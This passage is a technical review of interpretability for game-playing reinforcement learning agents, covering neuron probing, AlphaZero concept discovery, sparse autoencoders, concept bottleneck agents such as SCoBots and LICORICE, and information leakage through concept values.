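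Jiang and colleagues tested their names for four neurons by changing the agent's input in one state per neuron. When the hand totaled 20, neuron 28 was active and the agent drew no card. When they changed the total to 14, the neuron became inactive and the agent drew a card. The researchers take such results as strong support for their names, but any competent player would make the same switch, and changing the hand presumably affected many other neurons too. A better test would be to switch off neuron 28 while leaving the total at 20.

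In another test, the researchers changed the dealer's card from 9 to 5 and kept the player's total at 15. Neuron 17, which matched "the dealer shows 7 or more", became inactive, and the agent switched from drawing to sticking. The neuron's activation had been 1.07, and its connection weights were −0.195 for sticking and −0.083 for drawing, so it had favoured drawing by 1.07 × 0.112, or 0.12. The researchers did not hold the other neurons fixed, so losing that 0.12 may not have been enough by itself to change the action.

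### AlphaZero's concepts without words

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for chess concepts that people do not have. They compared the sequence of moves that AlphaZero's search preferred with a sequence it had considered and judged worse. For each such comparison, they looked for the sparsest direction v that satisfies

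v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ stands for the activations along the preferred sequence and z⁻ for those along the worse one. The direction represents something that the better plan has more of. They reversed the inequality to find things that the better plan avoids.

Many directions meet this condition, so the researchers applied two filters. The first filter kept concepts that could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the finished program's move in fewer than 20% of the concept's example positions. It ruled out 97.6% of the candidates. The second filter kept directions that were easier to reconstruct from activations in AlphaZero's own games than from those in human games, and it removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

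Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the concepts. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts, without being given a name or description of any concept. Together, they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying its solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards. All four improved, by 6 to 42 percentage points. Performance rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

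The experiment had no control group of grandmasters who studied unrelated AlphaZero games. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may have prompted players to look for counterintuitive moves in general. Their tests on the earlier versions of AlphaZero did include a control, and training on a concept's examples worked better than training on random positions. But training on the examples also improved play on random positions more than the control did, so the examples seem to have taught some chess skill that was not specific to the concept.

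In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakened Black's king, which allowed a queen sacrifice several moves later. A second puzzle for the same concept involves a quiet queen move and a surprising pawn sacrifice. Schut and colleagues describe the shared idea as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to achieve longer-term goals. This description is loose enough to fit many strong moves. They concede that it may not be clear what unites the examples, and that their wording may miss part of the concept.

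The grandmasters could learn the concept from the examples without a name for it, so their improvement is not evidence that the researchers' description is right. Explaining a single move still requires that description. The teaching experiment also didn't change AlphaZero's activations, so it cannot show that the direction v influences which move AlphaZero chooses.

### Sparse autoencoders on game-playing agents

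Sparse autoencoders, which Grant, Zhao and Wang used on robot controllers, produce thousands of features that could be named. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes sparse autoencoders as a set of linear probes "without known labels". People usually label a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, trained sparse autoencoders on Leela Chess Zero. Like Schut and colleagues, he compared good and worse sequences of moves, and he separated the features they share from those that differ. He picked out one feature that seemed to concern the safety of pieces and another that seemed to concern threats by rooks, each based on a handful of boards. The differing features were poor at telling good sequences from worse ones, with an F1 score of 0.57, compared with 0.54 for the features meant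 to be shared. These scores give little reason to think the features reflect Leela's plans, though they don't refute the two labels.

It is risky to name a feature from the boards that activate it strongly. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), which studied a model of the board game Othello, warns that inspecting 64 such boards by eye is "very prone to interpretability illusions". It instead uses statistics over the 2,048 boards that activated a feature most, such as how often each square was occupied. This reduces the chance of seeing a pattern that isn't there, but if two properties occur together, it doesn't reduce the chance of naming the feature after the wrong one.

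*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which the relevant concepts are known. The agent learned to sort objects into four buckets, first from examples and then by reinforcement learning. One of two hidden rules decides which shape belongs in which bucket, and the agent infers from rejected moves which rule applies. For each concept, the researchers selected features whose activation indicated that the concept was present with at least 80% precision, and tested them as a group.

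| Concept | Share of cases in which a selected feature was active | Share of activations that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of the chosen object | 78.5% | 72.2% |
| Chosen bucket | 100% | 51.3% |

The bucket features produce many false alarms despite their perfect score. If the agent chooses a given bucket in 25 of 100 decisions, features with these scores would be active in about 49. The autoencoder was also trained partly to predict the agent's action, which encourages it to produce features for the chosen bucket.

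One feature was active when the agent began an episode by putting a circle into bucket 1, a move that succeeds about half the time. Tan and colleagues interpret this as trying out one of the two rules, but the feature could equally represent an opening habit that involves no rule. Their study checks features against labels and recorded play but does not edit the features. Switching this one off would at least show whether the opening move depends on it. One reason to run such tests is that *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports a gap in language models between how interpretable features are and how useful they are for steering.

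### How far the Sokoban result generalises

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues point out in *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans* that the DRC has 1.29 million parameters, compared with 124 million in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. About 0.8 million of the DRC's parameters are in the final part that turns the plan into a move, so the layers that make the plan are even smaller. The researchers still cannot explain when the agent switches from one box to another, or why moving it by one square sometimes changes its plan.

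The result seems to hold across networks of this design. Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more DRC networks from different random starting points and labelled their channels automatically, by how well each predicted future moves. All four had short-term and long-term path channels and similar extension kernels. The automatic labels agreed only moderately with hand-assigned labels, with an F1 score of 73.7% for the box and agent channels. The similarity is therefore clearer for the overall structure than for individual channels.

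Other designs may be harder to read. The DRC keeps a separate set of numbers for each square and has few directions to represent, so one channel can stand for one direction. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports that a layer in a robot policy has far fewer coordinates than there are quantities to represent, so a quantity such as the gripper's action is spread over several coordinates. Each coordinate would then hold a mixture of quantities, and a probe or sparse autoencoder might be the only practical way to read one of them.

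Not all small networks that find paths use this algorithm. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, an earlier project from the same research group, describes a network that fills in a maze from its dead ends until only the route between the two goals remains. A researcher who expected every such network to extend paths from both ends would have looked for the wrong concepts in this one.

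Larger networks may also move further from human concepts. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a chess network with 270 million parameters. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in deeper layers. They attribute the fall to increasingly alien representations, though the deeper layers might encode the same concepts in a form that is harder to read.

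The Sokoban probes had an easier task than most because they tested for the agent's own future moves, which an agent that plans ahead must represent somewhere. A program might not represent a judgement like "the king is unsafe", because it could play well without one.

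## Agents built to decide through human concepts

Researchers have traced much of the Sokoban network's computation but still cannot say whether it represents "stuck". A designer can avoid having to search for a concept by building an agent with a concept bottleneck, which forces the agent to use it. The designer chooses the concepts before training, and the network first predicts their values and then computes the action from those values alone.

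Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024), in *LICORICE*, write such a policy as

π(s) = f(g(s))

where g turns the state s into a list of concept values and f turns that list into an action. The usual training method minimises

L = L_RL + λ · L_C

The first term measures how badly the agent plays, the second how wrong its concept predictions are, and λ sets the balance between them.

A bottleneck agent uses the concept values predicted by g to choose its actions, so it cannot act without g. A probe also predicts concepts, but the agent doesn't use its output, so deleting the probe leaves the agent's play unchanged. In a bottleneck agent, a user can also overwrite a concept value directly, without searching for the right layer or direction. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) notes that if two such agents collide, their concept values may show which one misjudged the other's position.

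The design guarantees only that the action depends on the numbers in the bottleneck. Those numbers may not match the concepts they are labeled with. If f is a large neural network, a user can see its input values but not which of them affected the action.

### SCoBots and the paddle in Pong

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, made both parts readable. Their agents, called SCoBots, play Atari games in three stages:

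1. An object extractor lists the objects on the screen with their properties, such as type, size, and current and previous position.
2. Functions written by people compute relations between the objects, such as the distance between two of them along one axis.
3. A small neural network learns by reinforcement learning to choose actions from these values. The researchers then copy it into a decision tree.

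The tree then replaces the network in choosing actions, so its tests are the actual reasons for what the agent does. In Skiing, for example, the tree steers right when the signed horizontal distance to the left flag exceeds 15 pixels.

The table gives average scores. For the guided agents, the researchers removed concepts they considered unimportant and, in some games, added rewards. The deep agents learned from the screen with an ordinary network.

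| Game | SCoBot | Guided SCoBot | Deep agent | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 5,080 | 5,043 | 2,127 | 8,503 |
| Bowling | 106.6 | 137.4 | 102.2 | 160.7 |
| Boxing | 97.1 | 69.0 | 90.3 | 4.3 |
| Freeway | 32.8 | 32.9 | 33.6 | 29.6 |
| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 | 3,035 |
| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 | 14.6 |
| Seaquest | 1,055 | 2,411 | 837 | 20,182 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 | −4,336 |
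| Tennis | 2.4 | 0.0 | −0.9 | −8.3 |

The unguided SCoBots match or beat the deep agents in every game except Freeway, where the gap is small. But the comparison favours the SCoBots because their object extractor reads nearly perfect positions from the game's memory, while the deep agents have to learn to interpret the screen. The deep agents were also weak in some games. For example, the same kind of agent scored 13,297 on an older version of Kangaroo. The scores show that these concepts are enough to play the games reasonably well. When the researchers added position errors and a 5% chance of missing an object, neural-network versions of the SCoBots learned about as well as before in every game except Kangaroo.

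In Pong, the unguided SCoBot's tree based its move on the vertical distance between its own paddle and the enemy's, and made little use of the ball. The game makes the enemy follow the ball with a slight delay, and over 100,000 frames of random play, the heights of the ball and the enemy's paddle had a correlation of 99.6%. Saliency maps of the deep agents highlighted the ball and both paddles, which seemed to fit what most people would say a good agent does, which is move its paddle to meet the ball.

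Delfosse and colleagues then made the enemy invisible while it went on playing. Both the SCoBots and the deep agents fell to about the level of random play. When the researchers removed the enemy from the SCoBots' list of objects, the resulting agents could play with or without a visible enemy.

Despite the bottleneck, the agent relied on a proxy. It had the correct position of the enemy's paddle and used that instead of the ball's position. The researchers noticed because they could read the tree. For the deep agents, the evidence comes from hiding the paddle. This evidence is a little weaker, because the missing paddle might also confuse a network that does watch the ball. In a second, fairer test, the enemy stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball. Delfosse and colleagues cite both tests as reasons to doubt the saliency maps.

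Removing the relations also made the readable decision trees perform worse in six of the nine games. The neural-network versions did noticeably worse in only one, because a network can work out distances for itself. The approach works less well for things that are not objects, such as the maze in Ms. Pacman.

### Labelling and choosing the concepts

When concepts cannot be read from a game's memory, someone has to label them. Ordinary joint training needs a label for every state the agent visits, which meant 1 to 15 million labels in the five environments that Ye and colleagues tested. Their method, LICORICE, used 300 to 500 labels in three simple environments, 3,000 in Boxing and 5,000 in Pong, and still reached nearly the maximum reward in all five.

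LICORICE alternates between training g on labelled states and training f by reinforcement learning while g stays fixed. It collects new states as the policy improves, because a better agent reaches situations that a weaker one never reaches. It also skips many states at random, since successive frames are nearly identical, and requests labels for the states on which several concept predictors disagree most. If three of five predictors classify a door as open and two classify it as shut, the disagreement is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4.

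Ye and colleagues also tried GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as the labeller. The agents reached 83% and 88% of the maximum reward in two grid worlds, but less than 25% in the other three environments. In DoorKey, where the agent has to fetch a key and open a door, 31% of the trained agent's concept predictions were wrong, close to GPT-4o's error rate of 30%. Such an agent might turn away from an open door because its bottleneck wrongly represents the door as shut. That explanation would be faithful to the agent even though it is false about the game.

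A designer also has to decide which concepts to include. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, start from the idea that a concept matters if removing it would make the agent confuse states that need different actions. They treat a set of concepts as a state abstraction, a rule that groups states together, and measure how different two states are by

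D(s, s′) = the largest value of |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)| over all actions a

where Q(s, a) is the reward the agent can expect after action a in state s. The error ε of a concept set is the largest D between two states with identical concept values. An existing theorem then limits how much value the best policy based on those concepts can lose:

loss ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)²

where γ is the discount on later rewards.

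In one example, four states form a ring. An agent earns 1 point per step in states 1 and 3 and nothing in states 2 and 4, and can stay or move either way. The concept "even" separates the good states from the bad ones, so the agent can stay in 1 and 3 and leave 2 and 4. Its average value is 9.5. The concept "multiple of 3" picks out only state 3, so the agent has to treat states 1, 2 and 4 alike. It leaves state 1 when it should stay, and its average value falls to 9.1.

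The example also shows how loose the guarantee can be. A discount of 0.9 reproduces both averages. With "even", ε is 0, so the theorem's bound on the loss is 0, which is correct. With "multiple of 3", staying is worth 10 in state 1 and 8.1 in state 2, so ε is 1.9 and the bound is 3.8/0.01 = 380. The actual loss is at most 0.9, and no policy in this task can be worth more than 10.

The selection algorithm, Decision-Relevant Selection (DRS), looks for a fixed number of concepts that preserve as much as possible of what D measures. The researchers had it choose a quarter of the candidate concepts and compared it with three simpler methods. With perfect concept predictions, DRS agents earned higher rewards than the best alternative in four of five environments, by 159% in CartPole, 44% in a simulation of insulin dosing, 28% in MiniGrid and 5% in Boxing. They did poorly in Pong, though they did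 well there with imperfect predictions. DRS agents also earned the highest rewards when half of the concepts were corrected during play, although the lead in Boxing was only 0.5%. The guarantee that DRS finds the smallest ε does not strictly cover these experiments, because the researchers relaxed one of its constraints and used a setting that the proof excludes.

DRS selects concepts that are useful for decisions in the states it is given. If the enemy's paddle tracks the ball in all of those states, the paddle's position distinguishes the states almost as well as the ball's position does, and the algorithm has little basis for selecting the ball. Someone who wants an agent that relies on the ball's position still has to supply states in which the paddle does not track the ball.

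### Deciding from predicted consequences

The concepts so far mostly describe the present. Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, built agents whose concepts describe what will happen if they take an action, such as how much their speed will change or whether they will land safely. The value of an action is

Q(s, a) = C(F(s, a))

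where F(s, a) lists the predicted amounts of each feature, added up over the future, and C is a network that combines them. Yau and colleagues' belief map recorded an agent's expectations alongside its values. Here the values come from the expectations.

To explain why the agent prefers action a to action b, the method assigns each feature a weight such that

Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) = Σ wᵢ · (Fᵢ(s, a) − Fᵢ(s, b))

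Lin and colleagues call an explanation sound if this sum is exact. They then shorten it to the fewest positive contributions that together outweigh all the negative ones. If the contributions are 5, 2, 1 and −4, the short explanation includes only the first feature. When C is nonlinear, the weights are not unique even if the sum is exact. Lin and colleagues calculate them by averaging C's slope along a straight line between the two predictions, but another rule could divide the same difference differently.

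The agents learned about as well as standard ones in CartPole and Lunar Lander, and as well or better in a strategy game. Their explanations also exposed mistakes. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, it pushed left near the right edge of the track, mainly because of the edge. In the mirror-image situation near the left edge, it still pushed left, and according to the explanation it did so because of the pole's angle. The agent had apparently not learned how dangerous the left edge was. In the strategy game, an agent lost its bottom base because it expected too much from a later attack at the top. Lin and colleagues found that its training opponent had probably never beaten it that way.

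### Prism's concepts have no names

*Prism* (Pravetz, 2026) tests whether concepts cause an agent's actions, but its concepts are learned, not human-defined. It uses K-means, an algorithm that groups nearby points, to sort the activations of a network trained to play Go on a 7 × 7 board into 64 clusters. A new policy then learns to play from the cluster's number alone.

Pravetz took 500 positions and replaced each one's cluster with five others, one at a time. The move changed in 69.4% of the 2,500 interventions. Some effect was inevitable, because the policy chooses moves using only the cluster and the rules on legal moves. The figure measures how often different clusters lead to different moves.

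The test of importance, in which the agent played random legal moves in the positions a cluster covered, is more informative. Random play in cluster 47, which covered 33.0% of positions, lowered the agent's win rate by only 9.4 percentage points. Random play in cluster 16, which covered 15.4%, lowered it from 100% to 51.8%. A concept that appears often in an agent's explanations may therefore matter less than a rarer one.

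Nobody has said what cluster 16 means in Go. The clusters also depend on the algorithm's random starting point. Groupings from different starts had a similarity of 0.214, where 1 means identical and 0 is the level expected by chance. The same design failed in the Atari game Breakout, where the score fell from 15.1 points per life to 0.3. Pravetz attributes this to clusters that leave out the ball's movement. A drop like this can make it obvious that a strict bottleneck lacks something essential.

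### How extra information gets through

A bottleneck can also hide a missing concept. Many networks pass on soft concept values, such as a probability of 0.92, instead of a hard yes or no. Small differences between these values can carry information unrelated to the concept, which researchers call leakage.

Consider a Sokoban agent whose only concept is "the box would get stuck":

| Position of the wall | Hard value | Soft value | Best action |
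|---|---|---|---|
| Left of the box | 1 | 0.92 | Go round to the right |
| Right of the box | 1 | 0.98 | Go round to the left |

With hard values, the agent cannot tell the two situations apart and chooses correctly half the time. With soft values, it can learn to go left when the value is above 0.95 and right when it is below, and it is always correct. A user reads "the box would get stuck" in both cases and is not told that the value also encodes the position of the wall.

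*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where y is the correct output, c the hard value, ĉ the soft value and H the remaining uncertainty. If the two Sokoban situations are equally common, the hard value leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the action and the soft value leaves none, so the leakage is 1 bit.

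Leakage can happen even when training does not encourage it. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to recognise two concepts in handwritten digits, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The data contained no 4s or 5s, so the true answer was always no. A second network then had to decide from the first network's two probabilities whether a digit was odd or even. It should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time. The probabilities varied with the shape of the digit, even though the first network had learned nothing about odd and even numbers as such.

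In another experiment, the correct output was "yes" if at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the bottleneck had concepts for only two of them. A network given the true values of those two concepts scored 0.875 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The bottleneck network scored 0.999, because joint training had encoded information about the third number in its values for the two concepts. A reader of the explanation would have seen two concepts and concluded that they were sufficient.

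These experiments did not involve reinforcement learning, and no known study has measured leakage in a trained agent. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), a dissertation, leaves open whether bottlenecks with related concepts would leak. There is reason to expect leakage when an agent learns g and f together from reward, because any useful information that leaks improves its play. Training g separately, as LICORICE does, removes that incentive, but Mahinpei and colleagues' digit network leaked even though it had learned its concepts separately. SCoBots are less prone to leakage because fixed functions compute their relations. Their mistake in Pong was not leakage under the formula above, because the true position of the enemy's paddle already contained the information about the ball.

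Some designs deliberately let agents use information beyond their concepts. In *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023) trained teams of robots to play tag, with concepts such as which opponent to chase. One version of their agents has a side channel that carries whatever the concepts leave out. They conjecture that the larger this channel is, the less the concepts explain, and they note that users can correct the concepts but not the side channel.

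The channel's values are made uncorrelated with the concepts to keep out concept information. Mahinpei and colleagues found that this kind of remedy is incomplete, because uncorrelated values can still share information. For example, if x is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then x² is uncorrelated with x even though x determines it completely.

### What it costs to stop the leak

Rounding every concept to yes or no removes the code in the Sokoban example. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls this an ad hoc remedy. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together capture much about the data. Rounding also removes information the task may need. A model designed to avoid leakage identified bird species correctly 47.6% of the time with only 22 concepts, while one with 500 additional unlabelled values reached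 73.3%.

The bird experiment comes from *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026), which argues that real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so some leakage is worth having. Leakage can be benign if the model keeps the extra information separate from the part that a user edits. To encourage this separation, Espinosa Zarlenga penalises errors that the model makes after every concept is set to its true value. On average, 4.31 of the resulting model's five largest weights for each species were also among the strict model's five largest. The average overlap between two strict models trained from different random starts was 4.45.

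This is good evidence that the leaky model uses the named concepts in much the same way as the strict one, but it doesn't show that those concepts fully explain the model's decisions. Hundreds of small weights on unlabelled values can add up to more than five large ones, and the 26-point gain in accuracy presumably comes from those values. A list of concept values also doesn't show how much it omits, whereas ICON reports the unexplained share.

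Another remedy is to penalise leakage during training. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) penalises concept values that reveal too much about the final answer, and reports that they then also reveal less about one another. But a penalty only removes information, so an agent without a concept for the wall's position would go back to guessing.

The same work uses corrections to test faithfulness. If a model relies on what its concepts mean, replacing wrong values with true ones should improve its output. A decline suggests that the correction removed information that had leaked into the values. Ye and colleagues ran a similar test on agents. They disturbed the concept values, then corrected them one concept at a time. Rewards fell and then recovered, and in two DoorKey examples, correcting only whether the door was open changed the action. This shows that the agents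 use these values, but the test would not reveal a side channel, because Espinosa Zarlenga's leaky model also improved with corrections.

A decline is also ambiguous, because a correction can hurt an agent even when nothing has leaked. A Pong agent might place both the ball and its own paddle 10 pixels too high. The errors cancel out, so it moves correctly. If a user corrects only the ball, the agent acts on a false gap of 10 pixels and moves the wrong way. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that a correction can do any amount of harm even when a model comes arbitrarily close to Espinosa Zarlenga's conditions for benign leakage.

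Training a model to do well after a user corrects every concept does not reliably help, because users usually correct only a few. Verghese and colleagues therefore also penalize the model during training whenever correcting one more concept makes its output worse. Using both methods made harmful corrections much rarer and much less harmful without reducing accuracy, but neither method measures how much information bypasses the concepts.

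*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) examines bottlenecks that researchers add to a network after training. It finds that concept values can be unfaithful without any leakage, and that the next stage can use leaked information even when the concept values are faithful, so both faithfulness and leakage need checking.

### Which agent the explanation describes

A bottleneck makes an agent's own decisions explainable, but it does not explain those of a black-box agent trained without one, even if both play the same game equally well. The bottleneck changes what information the policy receives, so training may produce a different strategy. In Pong, the researchers used the SCoBot's tree to form a hypothesis about the deep agents, but they still had to hide the enemy's paddle to test it.

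Prism shows how far a bottleneck policy can differ from the original agent, even when the bottleneck uses that agent's own activations. One of its Go agents had learned by imitating an expert program. During play, every position fell into the same cluster, so the bottleneck policy responded to every board in the same way, yet it still won 98% of its games against a weak opponent. A very short explanation would describe this policy accurately but would not explain how the original agent chose its moves.
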